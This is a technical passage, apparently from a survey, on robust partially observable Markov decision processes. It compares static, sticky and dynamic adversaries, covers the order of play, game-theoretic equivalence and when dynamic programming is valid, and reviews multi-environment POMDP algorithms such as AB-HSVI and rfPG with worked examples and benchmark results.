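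Varying probabilities over time is therefore not enough. Nilim and El Ghaoui's time-varying nature cannot react to the history, and $s$ can occur at only one time step in the guessing game, so nature chooses only one $p$ and the agent can still guarantee 0.625.

Treating the agent's histories as the states of a fully observed process also explains the gap. "Signal 1" and "signal 2" are then two states, and the table of winning probabilities gives the expected reward of each guess. A static adversary has to use the same $p$ in both states, so its uncertainty set is not s-rectangular by Grand-Clément's test, although the original set was (s,a)-rectangular. A dynamic adversary can choose a different $p$ in each state.

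Whether nature should be able to choose a different $p$ for each signal depends on what $s$ stands for. Suppose that $s$ is a jammed valve, the signal is the colour of a warning light, and $p$ is the probability that the valve frees itself. If the jam is the same whatever the light's colour, then $p$ cannot depend on the colour, and the static adversary is the right one. If valves that jam under a red light may behave differently from those that jam under a green one, then $s$ combines two situations. A dynamic adversary covers that possibility without the modeller having to split the state.

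### The published counterexample

In 2024, Bovy and colleagues proved that static and dynamic adversaries can lead to different finite-horizon robust values in robust POMDPs that are otherwise identical. They call static uncertainty "full stickiness" and dynamic uncertainty "zero stickiness". Their proof is an example model with two unknown probabilities, $p$ and $q$, each anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

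The model works much like the guessing game. The agent receives one of two signals with equal probability. After signal 1, the process goes to state 4 with probability 0.9 and to state 5 with probability 0.1. After signal 2, it always goes to state 5. The agent cannot tell states 4 and 5 apart or see what happens next. From state 4, the process moves with probability $p$ to a state where action $a$ gives a reward of 200, and otherwise to one where $b$ gives 100. From state 5, it moves with probability $q$ to a state where $b$ gives 200, and otherwise to one where $a$ gives 100. In each case, the other action gives no reward.

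Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities that the agent takes action $a$ after signal 1 and signal 2. Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the values of $q$ that apply after the two signals. Adding up the paths gives the expected reward:

$$V = 45 - 40\alpha + 50\beta + 45(3\alpha - 1)\,p + (10 - 15\alpha)\,q_1 + (100 - 150\beta)\,q_2$$

A static adversary must set $q_1 = q_2$, while a dynamic one may choose them separately. The other unknown, $p$, matters only after signal 1, so being able to vary it does not help the dynamic adversary.

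Against the static adversary, the agent's best choice is $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\beta = 7/10$. The term in $p$ then vanishes, and the last two terms become $5q_1 - 5q_2$, which cancel. This is the same hedge as before, and it guarantees $66\tfrac{2}{3}$. Nature can prevent any policy from exceeding that value by setting both $p$ and $q$ to $1/3$.

A dynamic adversary can choose $q_1 = 0.1$ and $q_2 = 0.9$, which reduces the value of the same hedging policy to $62\tfrac{2}{3}$. The agent does better with $\beta = 2/3$, which removes the $q_2$ term and leaves $65 + 5q_1$. Since $q_1$ is at least 0.1, this policy guarantees $65\tfrac{1}{2}$. No policy can guarantee more, because the adversary can limit every policy to at most $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ by choosing $p = 83/270$, $q_1 = 0.1$ and $q_2 = 1/3$.

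| Agent's policy | Worst case, static adversary | Worst case, dynamic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1/3$, $\beta = 7/10$ | $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ | $62\tfrac{2}{3}$ |
| $\alpha = 1/3$, $\beta = 2/3$ | $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ |

Bovy and colleagues found the two robust values by plotting the value functions in a graphing program, and the algebra confirms them. Their proof sketch mistakenly gives the agent the same policy, with $\beta = 2/3$, against both adversaries, because that policy guarantees only $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ against the static one. The appendix correctly uses $\beta = 7/10$ against the static adversary.

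The robust values differ by less than 2 per cent here, compared with 20 per cent in the guessing game. After signal 1, only one run in ten reaches state 5, so nature gains little by choosing a different value of $q$ for those runs. The theorem shows that a difference can exist, but not how large it is in typical problems or how often it occurs.

In this model, an agent would lose more than it gained by ignoring the signal to avoid exploitation. With $\alpha = \beta$, the two adversaries again do equal harm, but the best guarantee is only $56\tfrac{1}{6}$, at $\alpha = \beta = 2/3$. Ignoring the signal lowers the agent's guarantee against a dynamic adversary by more than nine points, while the switch from a static to a dynamic adversary lowers it by little more than one.

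The theorem concerns finite horizons, but discounting does not remove the gap. In the guessing game the agent receives its only reward at a fixed time, so discounting multiplies both robust values by the same factor and leaves their ratio at 0.625 to 0.5. Under full observation, by contrast, the finite-horizon gap shrinks towards zero as a discounted horizon grows. Suilen's slides list a general game-theoretic account of robust POMDPs with discounted rewards as an open problem, but the guessing game already shows that a gap can exist in that setting.

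### Choices that become fixed along the way

Stickiness can also be partial, falling between the full stickiness of the dented blade and the zero stickiness of the changeable wind. In a third version of their drone example, Bovy and colleagues imagine a municipality that has declared no-fly zones and plans to install monitors there. The probability of detection can change while the municipality tries out different placements, but it stays fixed once the municipality settles on one. Nature must therefore eventually commit to a probability, but need not do so at the start.

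In the formal definition, nature controls a set $U$ of variables, such as $p$ and $q$. At every step it assigns a value to all of them, including those that have no effect in the current state. Such an assignment $u$ must belong to the uncertainty set. A stickiness function then determines which of the new values become permanent:

$$\text{stick}(v, z, a) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $v$ is a variable, $z$ is what nature observes in the current state, and $a$ is the agent's action. A result of 1 means the value of $v$ stays fixed for the rest of the run.

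To apply the rule, one keeps a record, $\text{fix}(\tau)$, of the values that have become permanent along a path $\tau$. The record starts empty. When the agent takes action $a$, nature chooses $u$ and the process moves to $s'$, the new record is

$$\text{fix}(\tau \oplus \langle a,u,s' \rangle)(v) = \begin{cases} u(v) & \text{if } v \text{ has no recorded value and } \text{stick}(v,z,a) = 1 \\ \text{fix}(\tau)(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

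where $\oplus$ adds the step to the path. A policy for nature is valid if it only ever chooses assignments that agree with the record. Under zero stickiness the function always returns 0, the record stays empty and nature is free at every step. Under full stickiness it always returns 1, so nature's first assignment settles everything. In both examples with signals, nature makes that first assignment before the signal appears, which is why it cannot use the signal.

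For the monitors, the function returns 1 when nature observes the drone in a no-fly zone. The city may respond to the drone's movements until the drone enters a zone, after which the monitors stay where they are. Because the function takes the variable as an argument, a single model can include all three causes: a blade whose effect sticks at once, a wind that never sticks, and monitors that stick when the drone first enters a zone.

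The inequality between static and dynamic values extends to this whole range. Suppose one stickiness function returns 1 wherever another does, and possibly elsewhere. The first then fixes each variable no later than the second. Any policy for nature that is valid under the first therefore keeps every value the second fixes, so it is also valid under the second. Extra stickiness can only remove options from nature, so it never lowers the agent's robust value.

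Bovy and colleagues also define "observation-based" stickiness, under which a variable becomes fixed as soon as it could have influenced a transition, given what nature observes and the agent's action. For example, suppose a process has two states, with $p$ governing the moves out of the first and $q$ the moves out of the second. If nature can tell the states apart, $q$ stays free until the process reaches the second state. If nature can't, $p$ and $q$ both become fixed at the first step, because either could have governed that step.

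To test this rule, they extend their counterexample so that the unknown probabilities can affect the outcome twice. When the process leaves state 5 by the branch with probability $1-q$, the result of the agent's action is now also uncertain. Action $a$ gives a reward of 200 with probability $p$ and otherwise 100, and $b$ gives 200 with probability $q$ and otherwise 0. Nature can now benefit from waiting for the signal before it chooses $p$ and $q$, and from choosing again after the agent has acted. Under observation-based stickiness, it can wait but cannot choose again, because states 4 and 5 produce the same observation and $p$ and $q$ both become fixed there.

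| Stickiness | Can nature wait for the signal? | Can nature choose again later? | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | No | 74.03 |
| Observation-based | Yes | No | 71.90 |
| Zero | Yes | Yes | 70.85 |

The agent loses 2.13 when nature can wait for the signal and a further 1.05 when nature can also choose again. About two thirds of the gap between the static and dynamic values in this model therefore arises without any change in the probability during the run. In the guessing game, where nature uses $p$ only once, observation-based stickiness already gives the dynamic value of 0.5.

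## What the adversary sees and when it moves

The dynamic adversary defined so far can choose again at every visit and remembers the history. In many models, it also sees the agent's current action before it chooses. A modeller can grant any of these powers without the others. For example, wind may change from minute to minute without depending on where the drone has been or which way it is about to turn.

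### Choosing again and remembering

In the guessing game, the guarantee falls from 0.625 to 0.5 when nature sees the signal. If nature sees only the current state, letting it choose again does not lower the guarantee.

Nature may also see the signal imperfectly. Say it reads the signal correctly with probability $c$, somewhere between ½ and 1, and the agent doesn't know what nature has read. Nature's best plan is to set $p = 1$ when it reads "2" and $p = 1 - 1/(2c)$ when it reads "1". The robust value is then

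$$\frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{8c}$$

which is 0.625 when the reading is no better than a coin toss, about 0.54 when it is right three times in four, and 0.5 when it is always right.

Choosing again can matter more when the process keeps returning to the same state. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the agent sees every state but may not randomise. The process first passes through state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the agent then repeatedly chooses between two actions, one earning 1 and the other −1. Nature sets the probability that the first action is the bad one. It doesn't see the agent's action but can often predict that action because it knows the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always takes the bad action gets −3.84.

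| Agent's policy | Nature chooses once | Nature chooses again, knows only state and time | Nature chooses again and remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | −3.84 | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| Alternates between the actions | −0.40 | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| First action throughout after state 1, second throughout after state 2 | 0 | 0 | −3.84 |

The alternating agent does badly when nature can vary its choice over time. The agent in the last row uses the opening random event as a coin toss, so only a nature that remembers the event can predict its actions. An agent with a real coin could toss it before every action and get 0 against all three kinds of nature, as long as nature chooses before seeing the result.

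### Before or after the agent's action

The order of play determines whether nature, the adversary, sees the agent's action. With full observation, the order does not affect the worst-case value of a deterministic policy, because nature knows the policy and can work out the action in advance. When the agent randomises, nature learns the action only if it moves second.

Suilen and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with an s-rectangular set, in which one number $x$, chosen by nature from [0.1, 0.9], affects both of the agent's actions. The values they report fit an expected reward of $100 - 50x$ for action $a$ and $50 + 50x$ for action $b$. If nature moves second, it sets $x = 0.9$ after $a$ and $x = 0.1$ after $b$, and the agent gets 55 either way. If nature moves first, the agent can toss a fair coin and expect

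$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 50x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50 + 50x) = 75$$

for every $x$. Nature can prevent anything better by setting $x = 0.5$.

The difference is larger in an example by Bovy and colleagues, with a non-rectangular set and full observation. The robust value is 30 if the agent moves first and 150 if nature does. These values fit expected rewards of $300p$ for one action and $300(1-p)$ for the other, with $p$ again between 0.1 and 0.9. In both examples, nature does best at $p = 0.5$ if it moves first. If it sees the action first, it can shift $p$ by 0.4 in whichever direction lowers the reward. This reduces the value by $0.4 \times 50 = 20$ in the survey's example and $0.4 \times 300 = 120$ in this one.

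To see why (s,a)-rectangular sets are immune when the agent sees the state, let $f_a(P)$ be the expected reward, including future reward, if the agent takes action $a$ and nature picks the probabilities $P$ for the current state. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, then

$$\sum_a q(a) \min_P f_a(P) \;\le\; \min_P \sum_a q(a)\, f_a(P)$$

Nature moves after the agent on the left side and before it on the right. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, $P$ has a separate part for each action, and $f_a$ depends only on the part for $a$. One $P$ can therefore minimise every $f_a$ at once, so the two sides are equal. If the two actions in the survey's example were not linked, nature could choose 0.9 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$ before the agent acts and still limit it to 55.

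Ignoring links between actions therefore harms the guarantee as much as letting nature see the action. Wang and colleagues point out that this can be unrealistic in the shopkeeper's problem, where an (s,a)-rectangular model lets customers buy little after a large order and a lot after a small one, although they don't know what the shopkeeper ordered. For a car at a junction, Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable to let nature choose separately for each action, because turning left and turning right lead to different surroundings.

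In *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, the same four researchers (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) model an adversary that picks the distribution of a random disturbance, such as the return on an asset or the time until the next job arrives. The adversary may or may not see the controller's current action before picking. They recommend one that sees it for portfolio management, where the system may react to what the controller does. For a workshop that makes goods to order, they suggest one that doesn't, since customers don't time their orders to the working speed the workshop has just chosen.

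The immunity of (s,a)-rectangular sets can fail when the state is hidden. Change the guessing game so that the agent chooses which signal's branch to enter, instead of receiving a signal at random. Branch 1 leads to $s$, and branch 2 leads to $s$ or $s'$ with equal probability. The only unknown is still $p$ at $s$, so the set is (s,a)-rectangular. Suppose a static adversary has to fix $p$ before it sees the branch. The agent can enter branch 1 and guess $a$ with probability ⅓, and otherwise enter branch 2 and guess $b$, which gives

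$$\tfrac{1}{3}p + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

for any $p$. Nature can hold every policy to that value with $p = ⅔$. If the static adversary sees the branch before it fixes $p$, it chooses ½ in branch 1 and 1 in branch 2, and the robust value drops to ½. A dynamic adversary gets ½ under either order, because it has seen the branch by the time the process reaches $s$.

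With several agents, the order of play also affects computing time. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker) studies games in which two players act simultaneously and nature picks the transition probabilities from intervals, with a separate set for each state and each pair of actions. For zero-sum games, the paper proves that the value is the same whether nature acts after both players or commits to its probabilities before either does. In the second case the players can know the probabilities when they act, so the theorem implies that this knowledge would not raise the value. An algorithm can therefore compute nature's worst distribution once for each pair of actions and then solve an ordinary game, instead of repeating nature's minimisation for every strategy the players might adopt.

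He and Parker state that the equality also holds in games where the players' interests only partly conflict and nature minimises the sum of their rewards. But in these games, two strategies may be best replies to each other under the probabilities that minimise the sum and not under others in the set. He and Parker therefore check each candidate pair against the whole set, and sometimes no pair passes.

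### A robust POMDP as a two-player game

Bovy and colleagues make all of these assumptions explicit by turning a robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which two players move a process from state to state and each may see only part of it. They do this mainly by adding a record of the values nature has fixed, here called $f$, to the game's state. If the agent moves first, one step goes as follows.

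1. In state $\langle s, f \rangle$, each player receives a public observation of $s$, which both see, and a private one of its own.
2. The agent chooses an action $a$, and the game moves to $\langle s, f, a \rangle$, where nature sees $a$.
3. Nature chooses values for all the unknown probabilities, in agreement with $f$.
4. The game moves to a new state $\langle s', f' \rangle$ with the probability that nature's choice gives to $s'$. The new record $f'$ includes any values that the stickiness rule has just fixed.

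The agent never sees nature's choices or the record. In the guessing game, the signal is a public observation if nature sees it, and otherwise it is private to the agent. If nature moves first, it must choose without seeing $a$. Simultaneous moves are equivalent, because the agent wouldn't see nature's choice either way. Suilen and colleagues note that even a fully observed robust MDP needs a game with hidden or simultaneous moves if its uncertainty set is s-rectangular and nature must not see the latest action.

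When the adversary is dynamic (zero stickiness), the game keeps no record of its choices, so they change only the probabilities of reaching the same few states. If the adversary is static (full stickiness), the game records its first choice, and each of the infinitely many possible choices leads to different states.

Every policy in the robust POMDP has a counterpart in the game, and the other way round. Bovy and colleagues prove that matching pairs of policies earn the same reward, both over a finite horizon and with discounting. This lets them apply game theory to robust POMDPs. For a finite horizon, they prove that

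$$\sup_{\pi} \inf_{\theta} V^{\pi,\theta} = \inf_{\theta} \sup_{\pi} V^{\pi,\theta}$$

The left-hand side is the robust value, and on the right-hand side nature announces its policy first. The equality means that neither player loses by committing first. Bovy and colleagues infer that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only its own. The equality holds whichever player moves first within a step. In the example with values of 30 and 150, both sides equal 30 under one order and 150 under the other.

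The standard existence theorems don't apply, because nature has infinitely many choices. The agent has only finitely many deterministic policies over a finite horizon, because its actions and observations are finite. Bovy and colleagues let each player randomise over its deterministic policies, which makes the expected reward linear in each player's mixture. The game then belongs to a class in which one player has finitely many options and the other has infinitely many. A 1986 theorem by Lopez and Vercher gives conditions for the equality in this class. Most of the proof shows that the robust POMDP can be put in this form and meets those conditions.

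In 2024 they left open whether the result extends to discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. For the equality itself, a short argument from the finite case is enough. Let $V_K$ be the discounted reward from the first $K$ steps, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Everything after step $K$ adds at most $\epsilon_K = \gamma^K R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\inf_\theta \sup_\pi V \;\le\; \inf_\theta \sup_\pi V_K + \epsilon_K \;=\; \sup_\pi \inf_\theta V_K + \epsilon_K \;\le\; \sup_\pi \inf_\theta V + \epsilon_K$$

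The middle equality follows from applying the finite-horizon theorem to a model whose state includes the time, so that rewards can shrink at each step. Copies of a state at different times must share the same unknown probabilities, or a static adversary would become a dynamic one. Since $\epsilon_K$ goes to zero as $K$ grows and the left-hand side is never smaller than $\sup_\pi \inf_\theta V$, the two are equal. Equilibrium policies for a long enough finite horizon come arbitrarily close to this value, but the argument doesn't produce policies that attain it exactly.

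### When dynamic programming is valid

Solving a game over whole histories takes a lot of computation, so researchers prefer to solve the robust Bellman equation, which requires only one value per state. Wang and colleagues worked out when this is valid for an agent that sees the state and discounts its rewards. They sort both players' policies into three classes. A history-dependent policy may use everything the player has seen, a Markov policy uses only the current state and the time, and a time-homogeneous policy uses only the current state. Nature's policy may also depend on the action, within the limits that rectangularity sets. A static adversary is time-homogeneous, Nilim and El Ghaoui's time-varying nature is Markov, and the full dynamic adversary is history-dependent.

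This gives nine pairs of agent and nature. Dynamic programming is valid for a pair if the solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the robust value.

| Nature's set | Agent | Pairs for which dynamic programming is valid |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Randomised or deterministic | All nine |
| s-rectangular, convex and compact | Randomised | All nine |
| s-rectangular, non-convex | Randomised | All except a history-dependent or Markov agent against a time-homogeneous nature |
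| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic | The six in which nature has at least as much information as the agent |

Those six pairs are valid in every row. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution of the equation is never higher than the robust value, and that the two are equal when both players have the same kind of information. Giving nature more information than the agent cannot raise the robust value, and the robust value cannot fall below the solution, so the two remain equal.

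The first row matters most in practice. Wang and colleagues observe that many papers on robust reinforcement learning assume a time-homogeneous nature but justify their algorithms with Iyengar's results. Wang and colleagues read those results as being about a Markov nature. The mismatch is harmless for (s,a)-rectangular sets, because both kinds of nature lead to the same equation. It may matter for a deterministic agent and an s-rectangular set, even if the set is convex. They give medical treatment as an example of a setting where legal and ethical concerns may rule out randomised policies.

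When dynamic programming fails, the robust value is higher than the equation implies, because the agent can use information that the adversary lacks. Sometimes that information is only the current time step. In one counterexample, the equation gives 1, but an agent can guarantee 1.2 against a static adversary by taking one action at the first step, the other at the second, and a fixed mixture of the two from then on.

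In another, the agent learns which probabilities nature has chosen. It repeatedly picks one of two actions, one of which always earns 1 and the other −1. The equation gives 0, since a fair coin is the best the agent can do if nature may swap the actions at any time. Against a static adversary, the agent can try an action at random, keep it if it earns 1, and otherwise switch for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this earns an expected 3.84. The advantage disappears if the set is convex, because nature can then make both actions give 1 or −1 with equal probability, which leaves the agent with nothing useful to learn.

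## Finite sets of environments and agents that learn which one they face

An agent can learn which environment it faces only if that environment stays fixed. In the simplest such model, nature picks one environment from a finite list before the run begins and never changes it. The list might hold models from several experts who disagree, or one model for each part of a robot that may have failed. The agent knows the list but not the choice, and the transitions it sees are evidence about that choice.

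### Multiple-environment MDPs

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the version in which the agent sees the state. Their model has one set of states, one set of actions and $k$ transition functions:

$$M = (S, A, T_1, \ldots, T_k)$$

Each transition function gives an ordinary MDP, and the agent needs a single policy that does well in all $k$ of them. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a medical treatment for two groups of patients who respond differently, when doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. The treatment can still depend on how the patient responds.

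Such a list of environments is a non-rectangular uncertainty set, because choosing an environment fixes the transition probabilities at every state-action pair together. If two environments differ at ten pairs, nature has two options. An (s,a)-rectangular set built from the same probabilities would let nature choose separately at each pair, giving it $2^{10} = 1024$ options, all but two of which would be mixtures that match neither environment.

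The number $i$ of the environment can count as part of the state. The full state is then $(s,i)$, and the agent observes $s$ but never $i$, which makes the model a POMDP. The agent therefore benefits from memory even though it sees everything that changes. If it had a prior probability $b(i)$ for each environment, it would update it after every transition by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(i) \propto b(i)\, T_i(s,a,s')$$

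A single transition can rule out an environment. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) defines the agent's "knowledge" after a transition as the set of environments in which that transition is possible. If the transition is possible in all of them, it changes only how likely each one is.

Usually nobody can justify a particular prior. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) warns that a policy that does well on average under an arbitrary prior can still do badly in one environment. The robust approach maximises the reward in the worst environment.

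### A coin that nature may not change

Suppose that in every round a hidden coin lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9. The agent guesses the result and then sees it. Nature chooses the coin without seeing the guess.

If nature must keep its first coin, the agent has a chance of 0.5 in round 1. In round 2 it should guess that the first result will repeat, which is right with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A second result doesn't help on average. The agent is surer of the coin if the two results agree, but they cancel out if they differ, and the chance in round 3 is again 0.82. After three results, the majority points to the true coin with probability 0.972, so the chance in round 4 is

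$$0.972 \times 0.9 + 0.028 \times 0.1 = 0.8776$$

If nature may switch coins before every round, learning does not help the agent. Let $g$ be the probability that the agent guesses heads, given all the results so far. Nature knows the policy and the results, so it can work out $g$ and choose the coin that usually makes the agent's likelier guess wrong. The agent's chance of guessing correctly is then $0.1 + 0.8\min(g, 1-g)$, which is at most 0.5.

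| Nature's options | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two coins, kept | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.8776 | 0.9 |
| Either coin, chosen again each round | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any bias from 0.1 to 0.9, kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Against the fixed coin, not knowing which coin it faces hurts the agent only at the start. It can expect 0.625 fewer right guesses in total than an agent that knows the coin, however long the game lasts. Over a hundred rounds it can expect about 89.4 right guesses, compared with 50 if nature may switch. But learning is risky if the coin isn't fixed. An agent that always guesses the last result is right with probability 0.82 from round 2 onwards against a fixed coin, but only 0.1 against a nature that switches.

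The agent learns more slowly when the environments are alike. With coins of 0.4 and 0.6, repeating the first result is right with probability 0.52, while an agent that knew the coin would be right with probability 0.6. Raskin and Sankur give a general bound for problems in which the agent can come as close as it likes to certain success in both environments. To succeed with probability $1-\epsilon$, it needs a number of memory states of order at most

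$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest non-zero difference between the environments' probabilities. Halving that difference quadruples the bound.

They also show that a finite memory isn't always enough for the best possible result. In one of their examples, the process goes round a loop a random number of times before the agent makes its only important choice. Each trip is evidence about the environment, and the best policy bases that choice on the balance of all the evidence. A finite memory can't keep an exact count because the number of trips has no limit.

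The loss from a small memory can be slight, though. In the coin game, suppose an agent has four memory nodes in a row. It moves up one node after heads and down one after tails, and stays put if there is no node to move to. If it guesses heads in the upper two nodes and tails in the lower two, its chance of guessing right settles at about 0.890, close to the 0.9 of an agent that knows the coin.

### What a convex set takes away

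In the last row of the table, nature must use the same coin throughout but may choose any bias from 0.1 to 0.9. It chooses 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from past results, and the static adversary does as much harm as the dynamic one.

The interval is the smallest convex set that contains both original coins. Replacing the two coins with the interval makes no difference in a single round, because using a fair coin has the same effect as choosing between the two biased coins at random. Over several rounds it does make a difference. If nature chooses a biased coin at random and keeps it, the first result helps predict the second, which it doesn't with a fair coin. Using a fair coin in every round is equivalent to choosing again at random between the biased coins in every round, so the convex set lets a static adversary imitate a dynamic one.

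A finite list doesn't protect the agent if it contains such a mixture. Adding a fair coin to the two biased ones lowers the guarantee to 0.5.

Filling in the interval can also lead to a worse policy. When any bias is possible, an agent that guesses at random and an agent that follows the majority of past results both guarantee 0.5 per round. A planner that maximizes only the guarantee is indifferent between them, and solving the robust Bellman equation gives the random guesser because the equation ignores past results. If the coin is one of the original two, the random guesser is right half the time, while the agent that follows the majority is right nearly nine times in ten.

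Memory can help even when the set of environments is convex. In the earlier bet on a third toss, memory raised the guarantee even though nature could choose any bias.

Raskin and Sankur object to earlier work that treats nature's choices in different rounds as independent. They say this simplification gives only pessimistic guarantees because it ignores what the agent can learn from the history. The same objection applies to most planning methods for robust POMDPs, which rely on convex, rectangular uncertainty sets or a dynamic adversary. Two papers from 2025 avoid these assumptions when the set of environments is finite.

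### An adversary that picks the starting belief

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, extend the finite list to agents that can't see the state. Their model is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. The transition, observation and reward functions may differ, and so may the starting distribution. The robust value is

$$V^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{i} V_i^{\pi}$$

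where $V_i^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$.

They illustrate it with managers who want to protect an endangered bird. The population is low, middling or high, but the managers can only observe it as low or high. They can control the feral cats that hunt the birds, or do nothing. One expert thinks a low population has a 60 per cent chance of staying low if the managers control the cats, and another puts it at 20 per cent. A third agrees with the first about the cats but thinks a middling population looks low 40 per cent of the time, not 50. The managers want a policy that works whichever expert is right. The experts must score outcomes on the same scale, because if one expert gave lower rewards throughout, that expert's model could be the worst case for every policy.

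To solve such a problem, Bovy, Probine and colleagues make one copy of the states for each environment and join the copies into a single POMDP, with no transitions between copies. Only the starting belief over the copies is unknown, and nature chooses it. Against a fixed policy, nature gains nothing by spreading probability over several copies, since an average is never lower than its smallest term. Nature therefore has only $n$ options, whereas in a general robust POMDP it has infinitely many.

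Standard POMDP algorithms represent a deterministic policy by a list of its values from each starting state, called an alpha-vector. A two-round version of the coin game has four alpha-vectors worth considering, and each entry is the expected number of correct guesses from that starting state.

| Policy | Coin with 0.9 heads | Coin with 0.1 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Guess heads, then repeat the first result | 1.72 | 0.92 |
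| Guess tails, then repeat the first result | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| Guess heads twice | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Guess tails twice | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The problem is now a matrix game in which the agent picks a row and nature picks a column. A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, finds the belief that minimises the value of the agent's best row. Here that belief gives each coin a probability of one half, and the best row is worth 1.32. A second linear program finds the mixture of rows with the highest guarantee. Here that mixture chooses between the first two rows at random and earns 1.32 with either coin. In general, the agent draws one alpha-vector at the start and follows its policy for the whole run.

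Most problems have too many alpha-vectors to list. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), an established approximate method, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief. It searches forward from the starting belief, choosing the action that is best under the upper bound and the observation that leads to the most uncertain value, and tightens both bounds as it goes. However, HSVI requires a known starting belief and closes the gap between the bounds only there. The adapted algorithm, AB-HSVI, uses the first linear program to find the worst starting belief under the current lower bound, runs one search from it, and repeats. It stops when the bounds at the worst belief differ by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The agent can guarantee the lower bound at that belief, and the robust value cannot exceed the upper bound there, so the resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of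 the best.

The researchers tested AB-HSVI on a version of RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot explores a grid with rocks at known positions. The robot receives a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock and −10 for sampling a bad one. It can check a rock from a distance with a sensor whose accuracy depends on that distance. The robot knows how many rocks are good but not which ones, and each possible set of good rocks is one environment. The results below are for a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock.

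| Rocks | Lowest value if the robot knows the environment | Robust value found | Worst value if it assumes the wrong environment | Time to solve each environment separately, in total | Time for the robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.31 | 15.55 | −1.35 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 | 15.88 | 14.17 | −0.88 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 4 | 17.17 | 14.37 | −1.35 | 44 s | 2,841 s |

No policy can guarantee more than the value in the second column, so the robot loses at most about 0.8 points with two rocks and 2.8 with four by not knowing which rock is good. A robot that plans for the wrong rock loses far more. But computing time grows steeply with the number of environments, and with five rocks AB-HSVI didn't finish within the one-hour limit. The algorithm also takes longer when the rocks are farther away. On a 4 × 4 grid with two rocks, it took 131 seconds when the rocks were next to the robot's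 starting position and 1,589 when they were in far corners.

In randomly generated versions of the bird problem, the algorithm finished within the hour for five of seven problem sizes when the experts disagreed only about observations, for two when they disagreed only about transitions, and for one when they disagreed about both. This does not show that disagreement about transitions is harder in general, because any of these models can be rewritten so that the environments share their transitions. The rewritten model can require a huge number of states, since it runs all the environments at once and lets nature choose which one produces the observations and rewards.

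### Improving a controller against its worst environment

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer lists, of up to about 131,000 environments. Its hidden-model POMDP is a multi-environment POMDP in which all the environments share an observation function. Nature again picks the worst environment at the start and keeps it.

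Their algorithm, rfPG, gives up the guarantee of coming close to the best policy. It searches for a good finite-state controller, whose parameters $\theta$ set the probability of each action and of each change of memory node. It first runs an existing solver on a small sample of the environments to decide how many nodes to use. It then starts from random parameters and repeats three steps until time runs out.

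1. Find the environment $i$ in which the current controller earns least.
2. Take ten small steps that raise the controller's reward in that environment, each of the form $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta V_i^{\pi_\theta}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Find the worst environment for the new controller, and save the controller if its worst-case value is the highest so far.

The algorithm must save the best controller found so far, because a step that improves the controller in one environment may make it worse in another and so lower the worst-case value.

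rfPG merges whatever the environments have in common, because evaluating the controller separately in all 131,000 of them would make each search for the worst one slow. If an obstacle may be on any of several squares, for instance, most moves elsewhere on the grid have the same effect wherever it is, so the merged model needs to describe them only once. PAYNT, a program from formal methods, then searches the merged model and returns the exact worst-case value and an environment that attains it.

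In a small grid, an agent has to reach an exit without hitting an obstacle that may be in one of three places, while wind sometimes pushes the agent south. The agent can't see its position, but it can detect an obstacle in its current row. Controllers optimised for one obstacle location hit the obstacle at least once on average in one of the other two environments. The controller from rfPG uses two memory nodes to work out the obstacle's location, and its worst-case value corresponds to at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting the obstacle once.

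Galesloot and colleagues tested how well policies carry over to unseen environments by giving each method only ten environments from the full list, then evaluating its policy on the full list. They also ran rfPG on the full list. In one run on an 8 × 8 grid with five obstacles and about 12,000 possible layouts, the worst-case values were as follows (higher is better).

| Method | Worst of the ten layouts | Worst of all layouts |
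|---|---|---|
| Solve each of the ten separately, keep the most robust policy | −180 | −284 |
| Gradient ascent on the average of the ten | −173 | −230 |
| rfPG on the ten | −149 | −220 |
| rfPG on the full list | not reported | −206 |

The rfPG policy generalized better than the others, but its guarantee held only for the ten training layouts. Its worst-case value was −149 on those layouts and −220 on the full list. Even the full-list value doesn't cover layouts with a sixth obstacle.

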